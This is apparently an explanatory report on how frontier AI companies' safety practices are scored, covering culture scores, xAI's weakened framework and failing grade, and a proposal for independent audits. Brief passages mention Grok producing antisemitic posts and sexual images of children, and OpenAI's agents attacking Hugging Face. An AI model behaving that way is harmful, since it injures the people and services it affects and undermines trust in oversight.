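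The median company scored 18 per cent. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and combining the best commitments would have scored 75. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

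The culture scores fall under three headings. "Tone from the top" covers leaders' statements of commitment. "Risk culture" covers training, safety drills and other habits that keep staff alert to danger. "Speaking up" covers whistleblowing and protection from retaliation.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | All culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
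| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower for risk culture, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA did best by promising regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of danger, and "risk-aware practices" in daily work. Anthropic got its 50 per cent for compulsory security training. These are modest measures to put in writing, and the EU's code of practice also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture.

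Scoring leaders' stated commitment separately from risk culture was useful, because Amazon and G42 each scored 50 per cent for commitment and zero for risk culture. But the commitment score is based only on what companies say, and doesn't measure whether their leaders have ever given anything up for safety. Amazon earned its 50 per cent partly by stating that it aims not to "expose critical capabilities that have the potential to create severe risks".

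Microsoft's result of 32 per cent is the average of three scores. The researchers gave the company 10 per cent for tone from the top, based on a statement that its framework manages risks to national security and public safety. They found nothing direct about risk culture, but gave 10 per cent for a reference to good security practice. Microsoft did better on speaking up, with 75 per cent, because its employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously and are protected from retaliation.

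Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score and contributed about 3 of Microsoft's 25 percentage points for governance. The other points came from decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight and transparency. Governance makes up a quarter of the total score. Microsoft scored 7, 13, 28 and 25 per cent in the four main parts of the evaluation, which averages to 18 per cent.

If Microsoft adopted NVIDIA's commitments on risk culture, its total score would rise by only about half a percentage point. A company that cared mainly about its ranking would have little reason to start with its culture.

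### xAI from Seoul to an F

Sixteen companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider risks intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risks below them. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had still not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu.

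When the deadline came, xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models. It promised a final version within three months and missed that date too, as the Midas Project pointed out in May.

The criticism grew in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages on X and the company released Grok 4 a day later without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", but acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with their releases. Both critics worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing.

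xAI published its final framework in August, about five weeks later. The timing suggests that the criticism helped, but xAI had been promising the document since February and had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework.

The final version was weaker than the draft in several ways. In February xAI had committed to having outside testers check its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give such testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but now said only that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's results in hacking tests had exceeded them.

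SaferAI had already scored xAI in July, also on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). xAI's score fell from 18 per cent in July to 16 per cent in December. The drop was small, given that Anthropic and Meta each lost one percentage point over the same months, but finishing its framework did not raise xAI's score. Critics had asked for the finished framework, but it made fewer firm promises.

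Most of what outsiders know about xAI's practice since then is bad. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel moved it from fourth place to seventh and gave it an F overall. Reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no test results on whether the company's models could automate AI research, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. xAI had answered the institute's survey in every earlier round but did not answer this one.

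The two new indicators don't explain the fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms. Its governance grade fell from D to F and its information sharing grade from C to D, with smaller drops in risk assessment and safety frameworks. Some of the lower marks may reflect the unanswered survey, because the institute uses survey answers to fill gaps in the public evidence. A company that already expects a bad grade loses little by refusing to answer.

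### Documents and conduct

xAI's results illustrate the main objection to these scores, which is that they reward good documents more than good conduct. In December 2025 xAI had the second-highest culture score of the twelve companies. It earned 50 per cent for risk culture by writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and 75 per cent for speaking up by promising to protect whistleblowers. Seven months later, a panel with access to wider evidence failed the company on governance. Conditions at xAI may have got worse in between, but the first score had never measured them.

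Scoring only the framework can also lead researchers to make the opposite mistake and give a low score to a company with careful habits but a vague framework. Google DeepMind's framework scored 20 per cent, one point below Meta's. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that also counts safety research and test reports, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that outsiders cannot tell the cases apart without independent audits.

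The Safety Index covers more conduct, including incidents, retaliation against whistleblowers and lobbying. Its panel found, for instance, that Meta's reasonable whistleblowing policy did not match its record of enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But the institute assumes that official company reports are truthful, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to observe. Staff surveys like those researchers use in factories would help, but the institute sends its questionnaire to the company, whose managers can choose the answers.

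Scoring companies' documents is still useful because SB 53 now gives written commitments some legal force. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. Lower scores for such wording give them a reason to be specific.

Stelling and colleagues also argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Their evidence for this is weak, and one of the four works they cite is about contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian teenagers, apparently by mistake. The Transparency Index's 2024 round is better evidence, though companies responded to it by disclosing information, not by spending money or time.

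### Auditors with access to the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify companies' safety claims using confidential information. The paper argues that publishing more documents isn't enough, because some details should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

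Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how it makes safety decisions. They could interview staff and see governance records and how the company divides its computing power. Particularly sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

This kind of access would let auditors examine informal practice. They could ask engineers when they last held a safety drill, then compare the answer with the framework. They could have used computing records to establish how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received. They might also learn from interviews how often safety staff asked for a delay and what happened to those who did, provided that managers don't choose who is interviewed. OpenAI's embedded assessors already face such limits.

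The authors distinguish four levels of assurance.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers particular systems | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider view of its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
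| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, in depth, and would return after a serious incident or a major release. Automated checks would follow the parts of a system that change daily. Each finding would expire once the facts behind it were no longer true. A yearly grade can't adjust in this way. The Safety Index of July 2026 was out of date almost at once because its evidence ended on 3 June, weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

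Audits also have weaknesses. A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. To limit this, the authors want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and they propose a separate body to oversee the auditors. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies and could gain business from the plan. Staff may also behave differently while auditors are watching, but this is harder to keep up over repeated visits and private interviews.

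The full findings would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would see a summary. The nuclear industry's INPO keeps even its grades secret, though the grades affect what plants pay for insurance. Brundage and colleagues want a similar incentive for AI companies. They recommend that governments require audits when buying AI systems, and specify that frontier companies need explicit insurance against AI risks.
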